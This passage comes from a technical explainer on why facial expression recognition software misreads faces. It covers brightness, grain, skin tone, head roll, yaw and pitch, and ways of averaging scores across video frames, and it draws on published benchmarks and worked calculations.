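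| Brightness | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Microsoft | Affectiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −75% | 30.6 / 94.9 | 36.5 / 69.2 | 24.2 / 77.0 | 9.7 / 14.8 | 12.8 / 29.5 |
| −50% | 67.5 / 100 | 87.2 / 99.8 | 65.8 / 100 | 80.9 / 99.5 | 64.0 / 96.4 |
| −25% | 85.1 / 100 | 95.0 / 100 | 77.1 / 100 | 84.8 / 100 | 70.0 / 98.2 |
| Original | 86.8 / 100 | 95.8 / 100 | 81.5 / 100 | 84.7 / 100 | 67.0 / 97.4 |
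| +25% | 86.8 / 100 | 95.2 / 100 | 80.6 / 100 | 85.4 / 100 | 66.6 / 96.8 |
| +50% | 78.0 / 100 | 82.6 / 90.7 | 71.8 / 99.6 | 71.1 / 92.4 | 58.1 / 90.8 |
| +75% | 45.2 / 95.0 | 3.8 / 5.6 | 22.4 / 53.0 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 7.0 / 12.2 |

No service lost more than 4.4 points when brightness changed by 25% in either direction, but every service lost more than 40 when it changed by 75%. The steep drop is probably due to clipping. Yang and colleagues write that a 100% change leaves the picture completely black or completely white, which is consistent with adding or subtracting a fixed amount from every pixel. If so, a 75% cut subtracts 191 from each pixel's value, and every pixel that started below 191 turns black.

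The services' errors at the 50% cut matter as much, because they came with no outward sign. Amazon still found every face but mislabelled about a third of them. Microsoft had been slightly less accurate than Amazon on the original pictures but was now 13 points more accurate.

### Wrong readings and missing readings

When the pictures were darkened by 75%, Amazon returned a reading for 94.9% of them, and about 32% of those readings were right. Microsoft returned a reading for only 14.8%, and about 66% of those were right. Out of 1,000 such pictures, Amazon would give 306 right readings and 643 wrong ones, while Microsoft would give 97 right readings, 51 wrong ones and no reading for the other 852.

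Amazon's overall accuracy is about three times Microsoft's, but whether it is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong label does. If a right label is worth 1, a missing label 0 and a wrong label −*c*, Amazon's total is 306 − 643*c* and Microsoft's is 97 − 51*c*. The two are equal at *c* = 0.35. Microsoft, which mostly returned no label, is therefore the better choice if a wrong label does more than about a third as much harm as a right one does good. Above *c* = 0.48, using Amazon's labels on these pictures is worse than having no labels.

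When a reading is missing, the downstream system can wait for the next frame, keep the last reading or ask the person, whereas a wrong label triggers none of these responses. But missing readings cluster where the light is bad, so an average over a whole day from a service like Microsoft's would mostly describe the well-lit hours.

### Grain and blur

Yang and colleagues also added random grain to the original photographs. The grain level is the standard deviation of the amount added to each pixel. The other figures are overall accuracy in per cent.

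| Grain | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Microsoft | Affectiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.3 | 95.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 66.1 |
| 40 | 75.7 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 27.3 |
| 70 | 52.4 | 54.7 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 5.6 |

Blur hardly affected Amazon's software, but it lost 34 points at the strongest grain, although it again found every face. Microsoft's software lost 43 points at the strongest blur but only about 10 with grain. In a dim room, Amazon's software might therefore work better with a camera that lengthens the exposure, and Microsoft's with one that raises the gain. This is a guess from separate tests, and the benchmark blurred images evenly in all directions, whereas motion blur runs in one direction.

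In *I am Only Happy When There is Light*, Jirak, Sciutti and colleagues (2022) made similar edits to videos of 14 people doing tasks with a humanoid robot, with 6,000 to 7,000 frames per person. A network called FaceChannel scored valence and arousal in the originals and in five altered versions: lighter, darker, slightly blurred, with 1% of pixels corrupted, and with 10 pixels of sideways camera motion. The researchers compared the scores for each altered version with those for the original, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical scores and 0 for no agreement.

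For arousal, the highest agreement for any participant was 0.97 in both the lighter and the darker version, compared with 0.58 with corrupted pixels and 0.36 with motion. Corrupted pixels and motion, both side effects of low light, therefore reduced agreement more than the darkness itself, at least for most people. The lowest agreement in the darker version was 0.09, so one person's arousal scores barely resembled the originals.

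Darkening and corrupted pixels also tended to cause errors towards tense and unpleasant, with higher arousal and lower valence scores. Blur and motion tended to lower arousal and raise valence, towards calm and pleasant. If real cameras distort images the way these edits do, the same person in a dim room could look agitated through a webcam that raises the gain and relaxed through one that lengthens the exposure.

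### Tests under real light

Changing an image's pixel values doesn't reproduce a dark room, because it adds no grain and moves no shadows. *3L-D* (2026) presents photographs of scale-model landscapes taken in real darkness, and its tests of programs that brighten dark images suggest that results from simpler collections may not carry over. Those scenes contain no expressions, but the same limitation applies to photographs of faces.

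*LLDif* (2024) compares eight programs on a low-light version of the RAF-DB collection. Their accuracies ranged from 75.2% to 82.3%. The paper's own program scored highest, but it had reached 91.7% on the ordinary version. The low-light version includes 12,271 training pictures, so a lack of dark faces in training probably doesn't explain the drop of more than nine points.

Williams and colleagues report the clearest results from a room with measured light. Twenty people copied a series of facial movements from a film, once at each of the three light levels, in random order. OpenFace 2, the predecessor of OpenFace 3.0, estimated the strength of each movement on the 0-to-5 scale. Its estimates differed from the strength shown in the film by an average of 0.82 in bright light, 0.84 in medium light and 0.88 in the dark. The correlation with the film was 0.46 in bright light, 0.42 in medium light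 and 0.37 in the dark. Only the differences between bright and dark were statistically significant.

The figures look poor even in bright light, partly because people copy facial movements imperfectly. Their imperfect copying shouldn't affect the comparison between light levels, since performance didn't differ between first, second and third attempts. The average error of heart-rate software working from the same videos rose from 3.2 to 23.8 beats per minute in the dark.

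The loss for facial movements is small compared with the collapse in the commercial benchmark. The camera's gain explains most of the difference. At the lowest gain, the face would have been invisible in the medium and dark rooms, so the study raised the gain and ended up testing grainy pictures of normal brightness. The camera also had a much larger sensor than a webcam, which would collect less light and produce more grain.

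*Cross-Centroid Ripple Pattern for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) describes another source of real low-light faces, the Oulu-CASIA collection. It contains visible-light and near-infrared video of 80 people making six expressions in normal light, by the light of a computer display and in near darkness.

Real lighting, unlike edited brightness, can change how a person feels as well as how their face looks in the picture. Williams and colleagues cite evidence that dim rooms make viewers more aroused, and Jirak and colleagues' network gave higher arousal scores to darkened pictures of unchanged faces. A higher score in a dim room could therefore come from the person's arousal or from the darker picture. *Food Emotional Perception and Eating Willingness Under Different Lighting Colors* used software to read people's faces while they looked at food under six kinds of light, to learn how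 the light affected their emotions. Some of the effect may have come from coloured light on the faces rather than from a change in emotion.

### Classrooms and skin tone

Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings*, tested HSEmotion and EmoNet, two networks that estimate valence and arousal, in three learning environments. Camera angle, lighting, resolution and skin tone all had statistically significant effects on the scores.

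A follow-up by the same group, *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms* (Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026), used video of 69 students aged 11 to 18 and also tested a commercial product, iMotions. It compared 7,430 pairs of pictures, each pair differing in one factor, and expressed the change as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Averaged over the three models, *d* was 1.07 for lighting, 1.04 for camera angle, 0.92 for skin tone and 0.76 for resolution.

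Cohen's *d* has no units, so 1.07 can't be converted to valence points. The researchers also measured the size of each shift but not its direction, so the result doesn't show whether poor light made students look happier or sadder.

The older *Reliability and validity of machine vision for the assessment of facial expressions* (2019) tested a program called FACET across different angles, distances, lighting and resolutions, and found an agreement of 0.96 out of 1 for expressions and 0.78 for action units. High agreement is possible despite the large effects described above, because this kind of score compares the shifts with the differences between faces. FACET's test faces came from standardised databases, where expressions such as grins and scowls differ greatly, so a moderate shift hardly lowers the agreement. Students at work mostly make faint expressions, so the same shift is large compared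 with the differences between them. The lower score for action units also suggests that these changes affect readings of fine movements more than readings of whole expressions.

Sadashiva and colleagues also broke down the errors by Fitzpatrick skin type, which ranges from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

| Model | Valence error, type I | Valence error, type VI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 0.179 | 0.230 | 28% |
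| HSEmotion | 0.211 | 0.262 | 24% |
| iMotions | 0.240 | 0.312 | 30% |

The error rose at every step of the scale for all three models. Their calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, roughly doubled between type I and type VI. A system that uses confidence scores to filter out bad readings would therefore filter less well for darker-skinned students.

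Exposure can explain part of this. Suppose one student's skin reflects a quarter as much light as another's. Under the same lamp and camera settings, if the lighter-skinned student's cheek has a pixel value of 150, the darker-skinned student's has a value of about 80 and twice the relative photon noise. In front of the window from the earlier example, the values would be 69 and 37, so the darker face is closer to the range where the commercial services failed.

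This is harder to fix in group recordings because everyone in the frame shares one exposure. Quadrupling the exposure would raise the darker cheek to 150, but the lighter one would clip because its value would be about 280, above the maximum a pixel can store.

The classroom figures can't separate the effect of exposure on the gap from the effect of training collections with too few dark-skinned faces. The other lighting tests are little help because two of the three databases behind Yang and colleagues' benchmark contain only European and Moroccan models, and Williams and colleagues' participants averaged 3 on the ten-step Monk skin tone scale, with none above 7. Filming students one at a time, with the exposure set for each face, would remove most of the camera's effect, so any remaining gap would come mainly from the software or the labels.

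## How viewing angle changes the reading

The picture depends on the angle between the face and the lens, regardless of which one moved. Lifting the chin at a level webcam produces nearly the same picture as sitting upright in front of a laptop camera that points up from the desk.

### The geometry of roll, yaw and pitch

Three distances describe a point on the face: x to the side of the midline, y upwards and z towards the camera. When the head rolls by an angle φ, the point lands in the picture at

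x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

Neither equation contains the depth z. Every point turns through the same angle, so software can measure the slope of the line between the eyes and rotate the picture back, losing only a little sharpness.

When the head turns by an angle θ (yaw), heights stay the same and the horizontal position becomes

x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

When the head turns, where each point on the face appears in the image depends partly on its depth, which an ordinary camera doesn't record. Software can use an average head shape to estimate where each visible point would be from the front, but it has no data on skin that faces away from the lens. A patch of cheek that slopes 50 degrees sideways in a frontal view disappears once the head turns it more than 40 degrees further away.

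When a face is viewed from the side, the horizontal distances between points at the same depth shrink in proportion to the cosine of the viewing angle. They are 97% of their frontal size at 15 degrees, 87% at 30 degrees and 71% at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, the features of a face 1 m away are as narrow in the picture as those of a frontal face 1.4 m away, but their height is unchanged.

Differences in depth also distort the features. The corners of the mouth lie further back than the middle of the lips, because the lips curve around the teeth. The values in the table are for an assumed mouth shape, with each corner 25 mm to the side of the middle and 10 mm behind it.

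| Angle | Near half of the mouth after yaw | Far half of the mouth after yaw | Vertical shift of the lip corners after pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 mm | 25 mm | 0 mm |
| 15° | 27 mm | 22 mm | 2.6 mm |
| 30° | 27 mm | 17 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 45° | 25 mm | 11 mm | 7.1 mm |

A symmetrical smile looks lopsided at 45 degrees of yaw because the near side keeps its full width while the far side loses more than half.

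Pitch is more troublesome because it can mimic a change in expression. When the head tilts forward, points further back rise in the picture relative to points further forward, by the difference in depth times the sine of the angle. At 30 degrees, the lip corners appear to rise 5 mm, as much as they do for the smile in the earlier distance example. A backward tilt of the same angle lowers them by the same amount.

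### Roll: three services cope and two stop working

Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes copies of each photograph rotated by 15, 30 and 45 degrees in both directions. The table gives overall accuracy and then detection rate, in per cent, for anticlockwise rotation. The pattern for clockwise rotation was almost the same.

| Service | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86.8 / 100 | 87.4 / 100 | 87.7 / 100 | 88.1 / 100 |
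| Baidu | 95.8 / 100 | 95.6 / 100 | 95.2 / 100 | 93.2 / 100 |
| Face++ | 81.5 / 100 | 81.6 / 100 | 81.2 / 100 | 81.0 / 100 |
| Microsoft | 84.7 / 100 | 84.3 / 100 | 80.2 / 99.3 | 3.1 / 5.0 |
| Affectiva | 67.0 / 97.4 | 66.2 / 94.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Amazon, Baidu and Face++ each lost no more than 2.6 points, as expected from the geometry. Microsoft and Affectiva failed because they no longer found the faces. Of the few faces Microsoft did find at 45 degrees, it labelled 62% correctly after anticlockwise rotation and 82% after clockwise rotation, though each figure is based on only about 42 pictures. Its classifier could probably have labelled many of the others correctly if the software had turned the pictures upright first.

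A roll of 45 degrees is unusual for someone at a desk but easy to produce with a hand-held phone. Affectiva's limit is more of a problem, because a person resting their head on one hand can reach 30 degrees.

### How a tilted head imitates an expression

Pitch changes the apparent shape of the brows as well as the mouth. The outer ends of the brows lie further back than the inner ends, so a forward tilt raises the outer ends and gives the brows a V shape. The brow ridge also protrudes further than the eyelids, so the same tilt moves the brows down towards the eyes. FACS coders look for lowered, V-shaped brows in AU4. A backward tilt raises the inner ends of the brows and lowers the lip corners, as in a sad face.

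The carved wooden masks of Japanese Noh theatre make it possible to study this effect without any muscle movement. In *Viewpoint Dependent Facial Expression Recognition*, Lyons, Plante and colleagues (2000) photographed one such mask at 13 angles, from 30 degrees backward to 30 degrees forward. Ten British and 10 Japanese viewers saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and had to judge it happy or sad. They tended to judge the mask happier when it tilted forward and sadder when it tilted back. A laser scan of a Japanese woman's neutral face produced the same pattern in 20 other viewers, with no significant difference between the two nationalities.

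Norman and Wheeler (2020) point out in *The visual perception of emotion from masks* that the early Noh studies each used a single mask and allowed only yes-or-no or either-or answers. A viewer who thought the mask looked slightly less neutral could not report that. The experiments therefore establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

Miyata, Nishimura and colleagues (2012), in *The Mysterious Noh Mask*, identified the muscle movements that tilting a mask appears to produce. Their participants adjusted the features of a frontal mask on a screen until it resembled a tilted one. To imitate an upward tilt, they raised the inner brows (AU1), lowered the lip corners (AU15) and raised the chin (AU17), as they did when asked to make the mask look sad. But they also opened the eyes wider, as they did when asked to make it look happy.

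The researchers then combined brows, eyes and mouths from masks at different tilts to find out which feature decides the judgement. Participants called the face happy 95% of the time when the mouth came from a downward-tilted mask, whatever the brows and eyes looked like, but 12% of the time when it came from an upward-tilted mask.

Part of the effect comes from shading. *Shadows Alter Facial Expressions of Noh Masks* describes an experiment in which adding the shadows of tilted masks to frontal pictures was enough to make the masks look sadder or happier, in the same direction as a real tilt. Software that moves the landmarks of a tilted face back to their frontal positions would leave these shadows in the picture.

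The brows matter more than the mouth for judgements of dominance. Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Is a downwards head tilt a cross-cultural signal of dominance?*, tested 119 Mayangna adults in Nicaragua, most of whom had never seen an American film. Each compared two pictures of a computer-generated man with a neutral face, one with his head level and one with it tilted 10 degrees forward, and chose the man more likely to lead through aggression and intimidation. The tilted picture was chosen by 84% of participants when the whole head was visible and by 72% when only the band around the eyes and brows was visible. Participants always judged the narrow band first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

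Tilting the head down can make a person seem more dominant, but in earlier North American experiments, covering the eyes and brows removed this effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Downward Head Tilt Can Make People Seem More Dominant*. Zachary Witkower and Jessica Tracy, the psychologists who ran the experiments, call the tilt an "action unit imposter" because it looks like AU4 (brow lowering) without any movement of the brow muscle. However, *Taking the Perfect Selfie* lists several studies in which a raised head looked more dominant. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review, reports that both directions can convey dominance but that a downward tilt does so far more strongly.

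Tilting the head forward can make the mouth appear to smile and the brows appear to frown in the same picture. An expression classifier might err towards happiness if it relied mainly on the mouth, or towards anger if it relied on the brows. People who label training pictures are exposed to the same illusion, so a network could also learn these errors from their labels.

### Yaw: the same moment from four cameras

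Namba, Sato and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, tested yaw on real faces by filming 12 Japanese people with four synchronised cameras at 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Each person imitated photographs of six emotions, which gave 288 pictures. Two certified FACS coders recorded which of 20 action units were present. Their coding of the frontal pictures served as the correct answer for all four angles, since each angle showed the same expression.

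The researchers compared the commercial program FaceReader 7 with two free toolkits, OpenFace and Py-Feat. For each picture, they measured how well the program's action-unit scores correlated with the coders' answers. OpenFace had the highest correlations overall, followed by FaceReader and then Py-Feat, but the effect of angle differed between the three:

- OpenFace got gradually worse as the face turned. Its results at 0 and 15 degrees didn't differ significantly, nor did those at 30 and 45 degrees.
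- FaceReader held steady up to 30 degrees and became much worse at 45 degrees.
- Py-Feat showed no significant change with angle.

Py-Feat was therefore the most reliable in the sense used here, but the least accurate. Namba and colleagues think it may have been steady because its training data included many faces filmed outside laboratories at various angles.

FaceReader also failed to process one picture at 15 degrees, three at 30 degrees and 12 at 45 degrees, though it processed all 72 frontal pictures. The statistical comparison leaves out these 16 pictures for all three programs, so it probably understates the effect of angle if they were the hardest ones. A fourth program, the AFAR toolbox, gave usable strength estimates for only 16 of the 72 pictures at 45 degrees, and the researchers dropped it from the main analysis.

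Namba and colleagues scored the detection of each action unit by the chance that a program rates a random face with the movement higher than a random face without it. All three programs detected AU12 (raised lip corners) and AU25 (parted lips) well at every angle, except FaceReader at 45 degrees. None detected AU7 (tightened eyelids) well at any angle, so a frontal camera wouldn't solve that problem.

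At 45 degrees, FaceReader lost the most accuracy on AU1 and AU2 (raised inner and outer brows), AU5 (raised upper eyelids), and AU25 and AU26 (dropped jaw). Together these form the standard expression of surprise, so an application that detects surprise would lose more accuracy than the average loss. OpenFace lost accuracy on AU14 (dimples), AU15 (lowered lip corners), AU17 (raised chin) and AU23 (tightened lips). These are small movements around the mouth, where yaw visually shortens the far half of the face most.

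In *Py-Feat*, Cheong, Jolly and colleagues (2023), who developed the program of that name, later ran a different action-unit model on the same photographs. Its performance tended to fall as the angle grew. Most action units held up fairly well, but AU9 (wrinkled nose), AU12, AU17 and AU26 dropped substantially at 45 degrees. AU12 had been one of the steadiest movements in Namba and colleagues' test, which included an earlier Py-Feat model. A list of action units that hold up when the head is turned therefore applies only to the program version tested.

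In a separate experiment, Cheong and colleagues covered parts of the face with black patches. Covering the nose reduced detection of AU9, AU17 and AU26, three of the four action units whose detection failed at 45 degrees. The nose protrudes furthest, so yaw moves it most relative to the rest of the face. This may explain why detection failed at that angle, although neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

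At viewing angles beyond 45 degrees, much of the far side of the face is hidden. Yang and colleagues' tests on cropped photographs give a rough idea of how much this reduces accuracy. With the left or right half of the face missing, Amazon's accuracy fell from 86.8% to between 72% and 77%, Baidu's from 95.8% to between 58% and 68%, and Face++'s from 81.5% to between 32% and 36%. Microsoft and Affectiva detected almost no faces. A real profile differs from half a frontal photograph because it also shows the outline of the nose and lips.

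### FERA 2017: nine views of the same video

Researchers had long known that expression recognition was less reliable when the head was turned. *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses* (Tősér, Jeni and colleagues, 2016) says that earlier action-unit software degraded seriously once the head turned more than 15 to 20 degrees. But different groups tested on different data, so their results were hard to compare.

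The FERA 2017 challenge gave entrants a common test of reading faces from different angles. Valstar, Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues (2017), in *FERA 2017*, started from three-dimensional recordings of people reacting to tasks meant to provoke amusement, embarrassment, pain and other states. They rotated each recording by computer to produce nine views, keeping the expression, lighting and face size the same. Entrants had to detect ten action units without being told which view a video showed.

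The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported movements that were really there) and recall (the share of real movements that the software reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The next table compares the organisers' baseline program with a later neural network from *Facial Action Unit Detection Using Attention and Relation Learning* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The scores are out of 100 and come from the challenge's validation videos.

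| View | Probable position of the face | Frames tracked by the baseline | Baseline F1 | Later network F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turned 40°, seen from below | 66.9% | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| 2 | Turned 20°, seen from below | 98.2% | 41.8 | 53.1 |
| 3 | Not turned, seen from below | 100.0% | 23.2 | 54.1 |
| 4 | Turned 40°, level | 100.0% | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| 5 | Turned 20°, level | 100.0% | 48.2 | 55.1 |
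| 6 | Frontal | 100.0% | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| 7 | Turned 40°, seen from above | 88.7% | 40.8 | 43.2 |
| 8 | Turned 20°, seen from above | 98.1% | 41.8 | 51.9 |
| 9 | Not turned, seen from above | 99.5% | 40.4 | 52.9 |

The positions are "probable" because the published angles don't fit the results. Valstar and colleagues list pitches of 0, 20 and 40 degrees in one direction and yaws of 40 degrees to either side. With those angles, views 3 and 9 would show the face turned equally far left and right, so the baseline should have scored about the same on both, but it scored 23.2 on view 3 and 40.4 on view 9. *Systematic Evaluation of Design Choices for Deep Facial Action Coding Across Pose* (Niinuma, Onal Ertugrul and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes views 7 to 9 as seen from above and views 4 to 6 as level. The original description most likely swapped yaw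 and pitch.

The baseline missed most smiles (AU12) when faces were seen from below and reported many false ones when they were seen from above. Viewers of the Noh mask made errors in the same directions. The baseline detected about 92% of smiles in the frontal view but only about 10% from below. From above, it reported a smile in almost every frame, including about 98% of those without one. These percentages are estimates from the published figures, which imply that AU12 appears in about 43% of all frames. The estimates use the share of frames correctly labelled as showing AU12, which is F1 × *e* ÷ (2 − 2 × F1), where *e* is the share of frames labelled wrongly.

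How the baseline worked may explain this. It tracked 66 landmarks, summarised the shape of the face in a short list of numbers, and set the one representing head pose to zero. One number can't describe both turning (yaw) and tilting (pitch). The baseline did almost as well on the level face turned by 40 degrees as on the frontal one, so the correction seems to have removed yaw and left much of the pitch. View 3 had the lowest score even though the program tracked the face in almost every frame.

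Later networks narrowed the gap between views. Shao and colleagues raised the average score from 41.6 to 52.1 and cut the difference between the best and worst views from 25 points to 12. Their network scored almost as well on view 3 as on the frontal view. The remaining losses are mostly in views 1 and 7, where the face is both turned and tilted.

Niinuma and colleagues' network averaged 61.1 on the same validation videos. On the final test videos it scored 60.9, compared with 45.2 for the baseline. It did best on the three level views, and turning the face made little difference. This suggests that placing the camera too high or too low hurts recognition more than placing it off to the side, at least for angles up to 40 degrees.

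Niinuma and colleagues also measured how much a network's accuracy depends on the views used in training. A network trained only on view 1 scored 60.4 on that view and 44.6 on view 9. When they trained on eight views and tested on the one left out, the results were close to those of a network trained on all nine. AU15 was an exception, with lower accuracy for faces seen from above, probably because the small change below the lip corners is hidden from that angle.

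These tests date from 2016 to 2023, and newer networks may be more accurate at large angles. But in Sadashiva and colleagues' 2026 classroom study, angle still affected valence and arousal scores about as much as lighting did.

### When the head is part of the expression

Correcting for head pose can also remove information, such as the raised head in a display of pride. Cheong and colleagues note that a nod or a shake of the head can signal agreement or disagreement.

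The Noh experiments provide some of the best evidence for this objection. Japanese viewers of the complete mask called it happy most often at a forward tilt of 5 degrees. At 15 degrees forward, they called it happy no more often than at 10 degrees backward. When Lyons and colleagues cropped the pictures so that the outline of the head was less visible, most of this drop disappeared. The viewers had apparently taken the bowed head as a sign of sadness, which counteracted the apparent smile. Miyata and colleagues explain that Noh actors also use the head as a signal, turning the mask up to show happiness and down to show sadness, which is the reverse of what the mouth alone suggests.

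The usual reply is that software can remove the effect of pose from the facial measurements and still report the pose. Py-Feat, for example, returns pitch, roll and yaw alongside its action units. A downstream system could then receive "no AU4, head 10 degrees forward" instead of a false AU4, and interpret the lowered head separately. This seems right for action units, because AU4 is a brow movement and tilting the head doesn't produce it.

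Software that predicts how a person looks to others needs the head angle as an input. The Mayangna participants judged the tilted face more dominant although no muscle had moved. A program that corrected the appearance of the brows but ignored the tilt would not match their judgments.

Reporting the angle separately is limited by how accurately the angle can be estimated. On a standard test, Py-Feat's pitch estimates were off by about 4 degrees on average. With the mouth dimensions used above, 4 degrees leaves an error of 0.7 mm at the lip corners, which is small compared with a smile that moves them 5 mm but not compared with a faint one.

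The measured angle also doesn't distinguish a person's posture from the camera's position. If a desk camera measures a face as tilted back 15 degrees, the person may be holding their head high or the camera may be low. Comparing the angle with that person's usual angle at the same desk would help, because a badly placed camera shifts every measurement by the same amount, while a gesture is brief. But if someone kept their head lowered for the whole session, this comparison would make it seem level.

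## Why one frame and an average over time give different readings

Even a person who sits still gets a slightly different score in every frame. Averaging many frames gives a steadier reading, but it can still be wrong. The readings also differ because one frame shows the face at an instant, while an average summarizes what the face did over several seconds.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

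Each frame's score combines the reading the expression would get in reference conditions with bias and noise. Over many frames, this becomes

average score = average reference reading + bias + average noise

Only the noise shrinks, because its positive and negative values partly cancel out.

Averaging *N* frames reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √*N* if the noise in each frame is independent of the noise in the others. For 3 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, or 90 frames, that factor would be about 9.5. The reduction is usually smaller because the causes of noise usually last longer than one frame. A half-finished blink or a slightly misplaced face box, for example, affects several frames in a row. Savchenko (2023), in *Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Frame Rate based on Multiple Testing Correction*, notes that the contents of neighbouring video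 frames usually correlate strongly.

Suppose the noise in neighbouring frames has a correlation of ρ, which falls to ρ² for frames two apart, ρ³ for frames three apart, and so on. If σ² is the variance of the noise in one frame, the variance of the average is

(σ² ÷ *N*) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*N*) ρᵏ], summed over *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

In a long window, the part in square brackets approaches (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). The *N* frames then reduce noise only as much as this number of independent frames would:

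effective number of frames ≈ *N* × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.9, 90 frames are equivalent to about 5 independent ones (90 × 0.1 ÷ 1.9). Averaging them therefore reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 9.5 if all 90 were independent. (The full sum gives 5.3 frames and a factor of 2.3.) The 0.9 is an assumption, and finding the real value for a given camera and program would require a recording of a still face.

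A faster camera doesn't help much. At 60 frames per second, the same 3 seconds contain 180 frames, but neighbouring frames are closer together in time, so their correlation rises to about 0.95 and the effective number of independent frames stays at about 5. Skipping frames does little harm for the same reason. Using every tenth frame leaves nine, which are equivalent to 4.8 independent frames, compared with 5.3 for all 90.

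Savchenko's program takes advantage of this by starting with only the first and last frames of a clip and adding more if the classifier's confidence is too low. It ran up to 40 times faster than a program that processed every frame, and its accuracy was typically only 0.1–0.4% lower.

Whether an error acts as noise or bias depends on the length of the averaging window. If noise had a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of frames, however far apart, averaging 90 frames would reduce it only as much as averaging 1.1 independent frames. A cloud that dims the room for ten seconds has this effect on a 3-second average. Over an hour, the same cloud is one brief disturbance among many, and most of its effect averages out.

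### How a steadier reading can be wrong more often

Suppose the correct happiness score for a smile is 0.60, a badly placed lamp lowers the score by 0.15, and random noise from frame to frame has a standard deviation of 0.10. The scores then vary around 0.45. If the downstream system reports happiness when the score is above 0.50, and the noise is normally distributed, it will report happiness from a single frame 31% of the time.

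Averaging over 3 seconds reduces the noise to about 0.046, and the average passes the threshold only 14% of the time. A 30-second average almost never passes it, so longer averaging makes the system miss the smile more consistently.

If the lamp lowered the score by only 0.05, the scores would vary around 0.55. The same 3-second average would then raise the share of correct answers from 69% to 86%. Averaging improves accuracy unless the bias is large enough to push the mean score across the threshold, in which case it reduces accuracy.

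The outputs alone don't show which case applies, because both give a steady reading. Averaging also removes the flickering between labels, which would at least have indicated that the score was close to a threshold.

### Averaging scores and counting labels

Software can average the scores across frames and then choose a label, or choose a label for each frame and then take the most common one. These methods can give different answers. Suppose six of ten frames score 0.55 for neutral and 0.45 for happy, and the other four score 0.05 for neutral and 0.95 for happy. Averaging gives happy, with a mean score of 0.65, while counting labels gives neutral, by six frames to four.

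| Rule | Neutral | Happy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 6 frames | 4 frames | Neutral |
| Median score | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neutral |
| Mean score | 0.35 | 0.65 | Happy |
| Mean of squared scores | 0.18 | 0.48 | Happy |
| Peak score | 0.55 | 0.95 | Happy |

Counting each frame's top label gives a frame that scores neutral slightly above happy the same weight as one that scores happy far above neutral. Averaging the scores takes these margins into account, and squaring the scores first gives even more weight to frames with high scores. *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), a survey, lists the mean, the maximum and the mean of squares among the usual ways to combine frames, and explains that researchers combine them because the strength of an expression varies over a clip.

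Neither the mean nor the most frequent label is always better. If the six doubtful frames are blurred and the four confident ones are sharp, the mean is probably right. If the classifier is overconfident in a few bad frames, the most frequent label is safer, because every frame counts equally regardless of the classifier's confidence.

Counting labels can also hide how close a decision was. A face that scores 0.51 for neutral and 0.49 for happy in every frame gets the label neutral 100% of the time. A downstream system that receives only this percentage can't distinguish that face from one that scores 0.99 for neutral.

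Some programs combine frames before they calculate any scores. They take the list of numbers that a network produces for each frame and pass the mean of these lists, or their mean, variance, minimum and maximum, to the classifier. The result can differ again, because classifying the averaged numbers isn't the same as classifying each frame and averaging the scores.

### A short smile in a long window

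A smile that lasts half a second scores 0.9 for happiness, and the face scores 0.1 for the rest of a 3-second window. The average is

(0.5 × 0.9 + 2.5 × 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.23

This example has no bias or noise, and both readings are correct. The person was smiling in the frame that scored 0.9, but wasn't smiling for most of the time covered by the average of 0.23. The average would be 0.5 over a 1-second window around the smile and 0.11 over a 30-second window.

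A downstream system needs a short window to react to a smile and a long one to track a mood. *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) describes expressions as often sparse in time, so a few informative moments matter more than the rest of a clip.

Taking the peak preserves the short smile, but it also picks out the noisiest frames. Suppose the correct happiness score for a neutral face is always 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of five independent frames would be about 0.22 on average, and the highest of 90 about 0.35. Noise therefore biases the peak upward, and the bias grows with the length of the window even if the person never smiles.

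### How much delay each rule adds

An average over the most recent frames reacts late because it still includes older ones. Exponential smoothing avoids storing those frames. It mixes each new score, *sₜ*, into a running value, *mₜ*:

*mₜ* = α*sₜ* + (1 − α)*mₜ₋₁*

In exponential smoothing, a small α gives a steady value that changes slowly. With α = 0.022, the smoothing removes as much independent noise as a 90-frame mean.

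The next table compares the rules over the latest 3 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The middle column gives the time until the combined reading passes 0.5 or switches to happy when a person starts smiling and keeps smiling, assuming the frame score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. The last column gives the highest reading after a half-second smile.

| Rule | Delay for a lasting smile | Reading for a short smile |
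|---|---|---|
| Single frame | None | 0.9 |
| Mean | 1.5 s | 0.23 |
| Median | 1.5 s | 0.1 |
| Most frequent label | 1.5 s | Not happy |
| Peak | None | 0.9 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.0 s | 0.33 |

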